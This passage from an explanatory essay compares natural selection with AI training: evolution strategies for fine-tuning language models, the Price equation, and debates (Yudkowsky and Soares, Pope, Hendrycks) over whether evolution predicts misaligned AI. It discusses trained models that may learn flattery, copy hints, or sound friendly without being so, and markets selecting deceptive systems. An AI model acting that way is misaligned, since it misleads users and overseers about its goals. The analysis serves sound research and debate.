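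Every possible mutation has a mirror image that is equally likely to occur. If one raises fitness by 0.1, the other lowers it by about 0.1. With a logistic rule, s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the first beats the parent's copy 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. Averaged over all successful mutations, movement across the gradient cancels and a small movement along it remains. If the mutations have variance v in every direction and s is smooth,

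average step ≈ v × (s′(0) / s(0)) × ∇f

where s′ is the slope of s. For the logistic rule this is v/2 times the gradient, so variance again sets the step size.

None of the assumptions is wholly true in nature:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Fitness is a fixed function of the genome | Organisms alter each other's fitness. Evolution may still follow a gradient locally, but it can also go in cycles or settle on a stable mixture of types |
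| The genome is a list of continuous numbers with fixed length | DNA is discrete, so neighbouring genomes differ in fitness but there is no true gradient |
| Mutations are equally likely in all directions | The average step leans towards the more common mutations |
| Mutations are infinitesimal | A finite difference replaces the slope, and the step size becomes entangled with the strength of selection |
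| There is one parent and one mutant | A larger population gives the same result if each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next arises. Otherwise lineages with different mutations compete |
| Genomes do not mix | Mixing breaks the simple argument but permits another one |

The replacement argument allows many mutations at once. If sex or gene transfer eventually mixes every gene through the whole population, each tiny mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. The mutations that spread between two dates each follow the gradient on average, and so does their sum. This version excludes one species splitting into two. Neither version covers learning within a lifetime, culture, or genes that spread while harming the organism that carries them.

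*Direct From Darwin* describes two related published results. The first is that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with Gaussian noise. The second is from Kucharavy and colleagues, who turned a standard model from population genetics into a class of search algorithms and proved that these become equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limit. Their algorithms do not track a changing covariance matrix, so they cannot reproduce the natural gradient, Newton's method or Adam.

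### Is this stochastic gradient descent?

"Stochastic gradient descent" usually refers to an algorithm that computes the exact gradient on a random batch of training examples, so its noise comes from the choice of examples. The single-lineage model has no training examples, and its noise comes from the mutations.

Batch noise and mutation noise differ in which parameters they move together. Suppose two parameters have no effect on average performance, but every training example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. Batch training always moves the two together, while mutation moves them independently because neither affects which mutants are selected. Batch noise also vanishes once all examples give the same gradient, but mutation noise does not.

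Critics can also object that the model's step need not be a constant multiple of the gradient, as it is in ordinary gradient descent. If the fitter of the two always wins, for example, the average step has the same length on a gentle slope as on a steep one. The formula above gives a constant multiplier only if s is smooth, with positive value and slope at zero. Another objection is that "fitness" is ambiguous, as Altenberg noted. Here f is a score, while s is closer to what biologists mean by the word.

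The proof can be defended as a narrower claim, that a simplified form of natural selection belongs to the broad class of stochastic gradient methods, which includes variants with momentum or adaptive step sizes. It is not meant to match the step size or the distribution of the noise. This defence is reasonable, but it restricts the result to the average direction of movement. Anything that depends on the noise, such as which irrelevant traits change along the way, needs separate evidence.

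### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank's law covers any population, whether normal or not:

change in average θ = M f + b + ξ

He derives it from the two terms of the Price equation. He uses Price's form of the selection term, the variance times the slope of the best-fit line. With several parameters, the variance becomes the covariance matrix M, the "metric", and the slope becomes a list of slopes f, the "force". The transmission term, which covers direct changes to the parameters, becomes the "bias" b, and ξ is noise that averages zero. In the limit of a shrinking population, f becomes a gradient and the law also covers single models.

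Learning algorithms differ in what the symbols stand for. In plain gradient ascent, M is the step size times the identity matrix. In Newton's method, M is the inverse of the curvature. In Adam, M includes the separate scale for each parameter, and b accounts for the averaging of past gradients.

At the end of the derivation, Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says its value lies in the unity it brings to different fields. The force f therefore need not be a gradient. Suppose half of a population has θ = 0 and half has θ = 2, with fitnesses of 1 and 3. The relative weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so f is 0.5. The variance is 1, so the mean moves from 1 to 1.5. This would be true even if fitness fell steeply at θ = 1, where the mean lies, because no member of the population has that value. When the population is normally distributed, f is the gradient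 of log average fitness because of the shape of the distribution.

No experiment could contradict the law, since one can assign any leftover change to b or ξ. Frank distinguishes this descriptive use, in which one calculates ω from the shares before and after, from a deductive use, in which one starts from a stated rule and predicts the next state. If that prediction fails, the stated rule for M, f or b is wrong.

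### Evolution strategies

The derivation for a normal distribution assumed an infinite population. A finite population must estimate the gradient from fitness, which is a single number per model. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network, works backwards through the network's calculations to find the slope for every parameter, using a few times the computation needed to run the model. In reinforcement learning, it gives the exact score of each sampled answer (the gradient of the answer's log-probability), but the rewards still come from samples.

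Evolution strategies, which score noisy copies of a parent model, do without backpropagation. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used to fine-tune language models, each of N copies receives independent normal noise, σ × ε, and its normalised reward becomes its weight Z. The parent then moves by

η × (average of Z × ε)

This is the policy gradient with GRPO's normalisation, except that the random draws are models instead of answers. The copies always choose their most likely next token, so all variation in reward comes from the parameters. Unlike natural selection, the method adds new noise that restores the full variance in every round, so selection never uses it up. The weights also sum to zero, so the parent moves away from poor copies as well as towards good ones, whereas an organism cannot leave a negative number of offspring.

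The cost of relying on fitness alone is noise. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out the update for a reward that is linear near the parent. On average the parent moves a distance η along the gradient. In each of the other d − 1 directions it also takes a random step of about η/√N, where d is the number of parameters, and together these come to

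η × √((d − 1) / N)

For a model with seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Making the two parts equally long would take about seven billion copies.

Yet 30 copies were enough when Qiu and colleagues tested seven models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30 and 17.9 for PPO, with equal numbers of training evaluations. The later *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a much smaller gap on the same puzzle. Its four-billion-parameter model went from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 rounds of evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO.

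### Most of the movement is a random walk

Hoy and colleagues also measured how far training moved the parameters. If almost every direction is irrelevant to the reward, the random steps should add up to a squared distance of η² × T × d / N after T rounds. With their settings (η = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30), this predicts a distance of about 87. They measured 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. After training on three more tasks, the distances were 173.00 and 1.84.

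The two methods moved the model in almost perpendicular directions. But when the researchers blended the two trained models, accuracy did not collapse at any proportion. This supports their explanation that nearly all of the extra movement has no effect on the task.

In runs on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, Dailey and colleagues found that partway through training, all or nearly all of the copies in each round scored worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Replacing the parent with the best copy would have lowered the score in nearly every round.

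Suppose, for example, that a model has 10,000 parameters and its reward is minus half the squared distance to an ideal setting. The parent is at distance 1, so its reward is −0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter moves each copy a distance of about 1, almost entirely at right angles to the direction of the ideal setting, and its reward drops to about −1. The copies' rewards vary by only about 0.012, so none comes close to the parent's reward. But two thirds of that variance reflects movement towards or away from the ideal setting. With 30 copies and η = 0.0024, the update moves the parent by 0.044, including 0.002 towards the ideal setting, and raises its expected reward to about −0.499.

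The experiments fit this account. Dailey and colleagues scored 300 random directions at several distances from the parent, and directions that scored relatively well far from the parent also tended to score well close to it. Smaller mutations produced more copies that beat the parent, but training was slower because small irregularities in the reward obscured the differences between copies. Moving a short way towards only the best copy also worked, though less well than moving towards the weighted average.

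In their own mathematical model, the reward rises only through the update's component along the gradient, although they regard the method as a new kind of optimisation, distinct from gradient descent. The result does rule out the more Darwinian explanation that the algorithm succeeds by finding improved mutants.

### How the method scales

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that larger models needed smaller populations, although they should need larger ones if noise grows with the number of parameters. On a set of arithmetic word problems, cutting the population from 64 to 16 reduced the reward by 0.035 in a model with half a billion parameters, but by 0.003 in one with three billion. They suggest that larger models contain more groups of parameters through which a mutation can help.

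Sarkar and colleagues instead reduced the computation needed for large populations. Their algorithm, EGGROLL, builds each mutation from a few short lists of random numbers, so a graphics processor can run many mutants together. They trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that even the simplest mutations of this kind add only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a network layer 4,096 units wide.

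Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as models grow, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For a model with seven billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the usual σ of 0.001 is more than 80 times larger. Because the theorem describes a limit, it does not give a maximum σ for any particular model, but typical fine-tuning runs do not obviously meet its condition.

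Using more of the feedback can also reduce the computation needed. The standard method averages each copy's reward over all training problems, which hides cases where one copy solved a problem that the others did not. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks results for each problem, weights problems by difficulty, and repeats those that the models rarely solve.

### Same reward, different side effects

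Ba and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO using the same amount of computing. On four mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 47.7% to 52.9% with GRPO and to 49.9% with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies did better when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 answers was correct, raising the score from 77.4% to 78.9%, compared with 78.0% for GRPO. In other tests GRPO often did worse than the original model on this second measure, which fits its tendency to concentrate on a few answers. Evolution strategies sometimes failed too, as when they lowered the single-answer accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 59.6%.

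To explain the wider coverage, Ba and colleagues considered a mixture in which copies with higher reward answer more often. They proved that the mixture's success rate on a problem exceeds the copies' unweighted average by N times the covariance between a copy's weight and its success rate. This is Price's selection term with success as the trait, since N times the weight is ω. They note that the actual algorithm merges the copies into one model instead of mixing their answers, so the benefit carries over only under further conditions.

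Researchers disagree about whether the random movement damages other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that it does. In Hoy and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over four tasks with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

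Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies generally preserved performance on tasks outside the training set, and they attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, so overfitting could also have contributed to their result. But training with GRPO on the same examples caused no loss of general knowledge, which suggests that small training sets do not fully explain the forgetting.

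## What the equations support in arguments from evolution to AI training

People often compare training with evolution in order to predict what trained systems will end up wanting. A version of the argument that relies on shared equations goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, yet it produced humans, who pursue other things, such as sweet food and sex with contraception.
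2. AI training obeys the same mathematics as natural selection.
3. Therefore, training an AI for a goal will produce a system that pursues other things.

Besides the two premises, the conclusion requires that the shared mathematics caused human motives to diverge from fitness. The Price equation applies to both wild foxes and Belyaev's tame foxes, so it cannot explain why only the tame ones like people.

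"Fitness" is also ambiguous here, in the way Altenberg described. In biology, a type's fitness is its actual contribution to the next generation, measured by counting offspring. Dark moths spread when soot blackened English trees, because birds found them harder to see, and pale moths spread again when the air cleared. Selection favoured dark wings and then pale ones. Adding that it favoured fitness throughout gives no further information, because fitness is defined by which types spread. In training, an engineer writes the reward function before the run starts. The closest counterpart of biological fitness is therefore the relative weight ω rather than the reward, and nobody worries that a language model does not try to make its own answers more probable.

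Some critics conclude that people should be compared with the traits that selection favoured, such as wanting sex, wanting children and caring for them. Most people still have these traits. A defender can answer that the traits spread because of their effect on reproduction, and that contraception has separated them from that effect.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion without claiming that evolution and AI training share the same mathematics. They start with squirrels, whose ancestors had to get through the winter before any of them had a brain that could plan for it. A blind urge to hoard nuts was much easier for evolution to find than an understanding of winter that would let a squirrel store nuts as part of a plan to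 survive and mate.

They explain human taste in the same way. Flavour used to be correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with having children, so genes that linked sweetness to pleasure spread. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was small until technology made Oreos and Doritos possible.

On this account, training also strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. The data may fit both "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped". Yudkowsky and Soares expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. Their case therefore depends on which mechanisms are easiest for training to find and on ambiguity in the data, neither of which appears in the Price equation or in replicator dynamics.

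In their essay on the differences between AIs and evolved species, Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters" to produce a required behaviour. They warn against generic biological analogies and focus mostly on one difference. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and selection could add only a handful of bits per generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network on every batch of text. One of their examples, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome.

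Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome's limited capacity helped to make people kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and a few genes could not encode a complete guide to faking it, so the simplest solution was actually being good friends. They argue that a network has room for a vast number of friendly-sounding patterns, so it can sound friendly without being friendly. They therefore reject a close equivalence between natural selection and AI training, and this difference makes them more pessimistic.

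The extra capacity could also help. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, points out that AI systems encounter human values directly during training and will come to understand them, whereas evolution could not give people a concept of fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They are right that understanding a value differs from being moved by it, and a larger capacity allows both.

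### How much the Price equation explains

The Price equation is the easiest of the shared equations to apply to training, because it holds for any change in an average. Biologists disagree about whether it explains much even in biology.

In a 2011 book, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield called the Price equation "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" and complained that it fools people into thinking they have built a model. They drew on the work of Matthijs van Veelen, a theorist at the University of Amsterdam. In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), van Veelen, García and colleagues likened the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you always have to score one more goal than your opponent.

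According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) replied to the critics that he had himself called the Price equation a mathematical tautology in 1995. He wrote that the same assumptions give the same predictions in any notation, so the equation solves no problem that other methods cannot. He values it for revealing connections between theories that look unrelated, and accepts that it is the wrong tool for many problems. Gardner, in *Price's equation made clear*, defends even the football joke, on the grounds that a child learning the game needs to hear that the aim is to score more goals than the other team, and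 biologists likewise learn from the equation what selection is.

Gardner's main example of the Price equation's usefulness is a long dispute over whether benefits to relatives or benefits to groups explain altruism. Gardner says the equation largely resolved the dispute by showing that the two sides were dividing the same covariance in different ways. Van Veelen and colleagues disagree, citing a simple model in which they say the equivalence fails. *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* replies that they did not analyse their model in the way intended in the original argument.

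*The problem with the Price equation* (van Veelen, 2020) makes a sharper complaint, that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless unless one assumes something about how fitness depends on the trait. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) illustrates this with an artificial population of 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A parent with trait value p has 1 + p² offspring on average, so the true linear effect of the trait is zero and the true effect of its square is 1.

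Price's usual form fits a straight line to such data, and here the slope was 0.984. The equation held exactly, but the slope did not describe how the trait affects fitness. Van Veelen then derived a second identity that includes the square of the trait. It also held exactly, and its two coefficients, 0.040 and 0.944, were close to the true values. Because both equations always hold, the fact that one holds cannot show that it is the right description.

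Van Veelen suggests checking whether the quantities a model treats as constant stay the same when the make-up of the population changes. The fitted slope fails this check, because the same rule for offspring would give a slope of about 0.5 if the trait ranged only from 0 to 0.5. Price had complained that the covariance mixes selection pressure with the properties of the population, and splitting it into a slope and a variance does not fully separate the pressure from those properties.

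The running example fails the same check. The best-fit line of reward against flattery has a slope of 4.05 before the first round of reweighting by reward and 4.27 after it. The slope approaches 5 as A disappears, even though the rewards stay the same. A penalty on flattery set at the initial slope would soon be too small to cancel flattery's link with reward.

Both sides of the dispute agree that the equation predicts nothing by itself. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection outside biology, likewise calls it purely descriptive. The equation would hold whether a training run gave a model exactly the goals its developers intended or went badly wrong.

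### Predicting more than one step

As the flattery example showed, the new average is rarely enough to calculate the next step. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* gives the exceptions. When there are only two types, the average determines the share of each. For a trait that varies continuously, one can assume a normal distribution and track only its mean and variance.

With as few as three types, the average trait value is not enough to predict the average after selection. Suppose the trait can be 0, 0.5 or 1 and fitness is 1 plus the trait. In one population everyone has the value 0.5, and in another half have 0 and half have 1. Both averages start at 0.5, but after one round of selection the first is still 0.5 and the second is 0.67.

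Replicator dynamics specify how each type's share of the population changes, so they predict every later step. But the ordinary policy gradient follows a different rule, and shared parameters increase the difference. The claim that training follows the same mathematics as evolution is therefore true but nearly uninformative if it refers to the Price equation. If it refers to replicator dynamics, the claim is informative, but it is false for ordinary training.

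Small random mutations plus selection provably move a lineage along the fitness gradient on average. A defender could cite this result, since it concerns the direction of search. But the gradient points towards higher fitness or reward from the search's current position, and many different minds could lie in that direction.

### Variants, capacity and motives

Even a perfect prediction of the shares would leave out much of what the argument needs, starting with the source of new variants. Price's version assumes that every descendant has an ancestor in the earlier population. As Frank explains, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation in 2009 to cover newcomers. If a fraction m of the new population has no ancestors in the old one, then in simplified form

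Δ(average s) = (1 − m) × (selection + transmission) + m × (newcomers' average − old average)

Reweighting by reward raised average flattery from 0.36 to 0.4875, a rise of 0.1275. If newcomers with a flattery of 1 made up a tenth of the new population, the rise would be 0.9 × 0.1275 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.179. We can calculate this only after the newcomers have arrived and someone has measured their flattery.

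A softmax policy has no newcomers in this sense, because every possible answer starts with some probability. Even a proof that no one has ever written down has a very low probability rather than none. This simplifies the accounting but does not explain why training finds one proof and misses another. That depends on what the model can represent and which answers share parameters, so explaining it requires studying the network.

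Motives are further still from the equations. Animal breeders use a formula that follows from the Price equation under standard assumptions:

response to selection = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. Suppose a breeder scores dogs for gentleness and breeds from dogs that average 10 points above the population average. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will be 3 points gentler. Some dogs may be gentle because they like people and others because they fear punishment. The calculation is the same for both if their scores and heritability are the same. The breeder will discover the difference only when a dog meets a situation that the test did not include.

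The same problem arises for a language model trained to answer sums when every prompt includes a hint. If all the hints are correct, a model that does the arithmetic and a model that copies the hint give the same answers and earn the same rewards, whereas a wrong hint would distinguish them. Because every answer earns full marks, there is also no variance in reward that training could use to make the copying model do the arithmetic.

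In the hint experiments by Soubki and colleagues, the Price equation held both for the models that learned to follow wrong hints and for those that did not, so the difference between them must have come from how often the training hints were right.

### What carries over

Some conclusions do hold for both selection and training, with conditions attached:

- If all options earn the same reward, reward cannot favour any of them, and the expected policy gradient is zero. The model can still move because of sampling noise, a KL penalty or stale samples.
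- Unrewarded traits that go along with reward will tend to spread, which is trait hitchhiking. Shared parameters can prevent this, as in the earlier example of a trait that had a correlation of 0.95 with reward but could not change.
- A trait that no option displays cannot spread by selection.

These statements don't imply that the result is good or bad. If honest answers earn more reward because they are also more accurate, honesty will tend to spread, just as flattery does when the highest-rewarded answers are flattering. The statements describe only a model's outputs, so they can't show whether its inner goals will match the reward.

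Another argument from evolution concerns the market for AI systems, not the training of one model. According to *The Selfish Machine*, Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development in a competitive economy will satisfy Lewontin's three principles. He expects this to produce selfish and deceptive systems, because natural selection tends to produce such creatures. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that the market weeds out unsuccessful AIs, but objects that Lewontin's principles are only minimum conditions for natural selection. Cases that satisfy them can differ greatly, for example in how faithfully things copy themselves and how abruptly fitness changes with each small alteration, so satisfying them does not determine what kind of creature selection will favour.

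### Pope's case against the analogy

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the most detailed criticism of the analogy. A "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it aligned with human wishes stop working. People who expect one often cite human history, in which civilisation advanced rapidly while brains barely changed.

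Pope attributes the human take-off to the way evolution divides learning into two levels. Each animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of that is lost when it dies, and only the genes carry over. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second performs about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Culture let humans pass on some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are rough and assume that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection.

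On this account, human progress jumped because evolution had been throwing away almost everything that brains learned. To repeat it, Pope says, developers would have to do three things:

- create an inner learning process whose own training signal makes no mention of human values
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process
- let it run without supervision

He considers this a bad way to build AI even for someone who cares only about capabilities. One well-known method with two levels of learning used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of it.

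Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, since they know the cause and do not use landmines. Likewise, if we understand why human abilities grew so quickly, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution gives us no reason to expect AI abilities to do the same.

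Pope makes a related argument about motives. He argues that people learn throughout their lives from the brain's own reward signals, so ancient and modern humans are like two separate training runs on different data, and nobody should be surprised that they turned out differently. He is objecting to the usual account, in which evolution trained humans in one environment and they then misbehaved in another. He adds that evolution had no chance to penalise a love of ice cream, because there was no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they do not want.

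This works better for wants people acquire than for a liking for sugar. If genes link sweetness directly to pleasure, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, evolution fixed that link in one environment and it now operates in another, as the usual story claims. And developers can only penalise behaviour they have noticed or thought to test for.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had granted that AIs could bring fast progress by doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but he expected a smaller jump than the human one. Mowshowitz suggests setting evolution aside and looking at that scenario directly, and asks why it would not speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He also remarks that if a company with landmine hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, that would be worth knowing. Pope replied in the discussion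 of the post that evolution is not a human organisation, so its failures are not evidence about how organisations fail.

Other critics dispute Pope's biology. Many animals already pass things on without genes, by teaching their young or by leaving behind structures such as beaver dams. If this is so useful and common, they argue, it is odd that evolution left such a large opportunity untouched until humans appeared.

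A newer objection is that today's models reason at length before they answer, which looks like an inner process running for a long time between updates. The likeness is limited because natural selection cannot reinforce a successful animal's individual thoughts, while a policy-gradient update changes the probability of every token in the reasoning, and the model keeps the updated parameters.

### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

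Some critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* think that selective breeding resembles training more closely than natural selection does. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and largely control their environment, much as developers choose the training data and write the reward. Breeders also have a criterion before they start selecting, which removes the ambiguity about fitness. Dogs are an encouraging example, since people bred them to live with humans and most are safe to live with. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because backpropagation calculates a slope for every parameter, while breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear.

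Defenders of the book's argument reply that breeders control only the traits they pay attention to. Selection made tigers bright orange because their prey, such as deer, cannot easily tell orange from green, even though the colour is conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the faces they wanted but also gave the dogs breathing problems. A trained model might likewise differ from what its developers intended in ways that no test detects. Breeders also start with a familiar animal and cannot change it much in a few generations, whereas nobody has comparable experience with neural networks.

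The critics answer that networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their data, so their untested behaviour is not arbitrary. The disagreement is then about whether the simplest such function is the one developers want. In the example with hints that are always right, copying the hint is simpler than doing the arithmetic. But developers can add wrong hints to the training data, whereas no one could change the conditions in which tigers evolved orange coats.

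*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concedes that it has no better analogy, but a reader who replied to the essay proposes learning within a single human life. In this analogy, the brain's reward circuits correspond to the training signal, and the values a person acquires correspond to the result of training. Brains and language models both start from partly random networks and learn from prediction and reward. Breeding is a closer match in one respect, because developers can choose what to reward, much as breeders choose which traits to select, while nobody chooses their own reward circuits. The same reader considers experiments on language models more relevant than this analogy.

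The Price equation fits natural selection, breeding and training equally well. Someone who thinks dogs are a better guide to AI training than wild animals must therefore be relying on other facts, such as who sets the selection criterion and how much they can observe.

### A precedent without an equivalence

Training isn't shown to be safe just because it doesn't exactly match replicator dynamics. In a model with one logit per option, replacing the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient makes the options' shares follow replicator dynamics, but copying a correct hint still earns the same reward. If this change gives no reason to expect worse motives, then the lack of an exact match is no evidence of better ones.

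Human evolution can also serve as a precedent for AI training without relying on shared equations. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, presents evolution as the only known outer optimisation process that has produced a general intelligence. One speaker denies that its differences from gradient descent matter for the lessons he draws.

The human example is enough to show that strong selection for an outcome does not always produce a mind that wants it. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far this example should shift our expectations about AI. Suppose someone starts with even odds that powerful optimisation usually produces minds that pursue other things, and that the human result had a 90% chance if this is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The odds then rise to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If evolution's peculiarities made the human result 90% likely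 in either case, the odds do not change.

Pope's argument amounts to the second calculation, since he thinks that evolution's two-level structure made the human outcome easy to predict, whatever is true of optimisation in general. His case depends on whether we understand the cause well enough to say that training lacks it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that biologists are still guessing how human values evolved and have probably missed at least one vital factor. If they are right, neither Pope nor anyone else can be sure whether training shares the cause.

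Evolution produced humans only once, so researchers can't vary the conditions and see what changes. They can do this with language models, as Soubki and colleagues did when they changed how often the hints were right.
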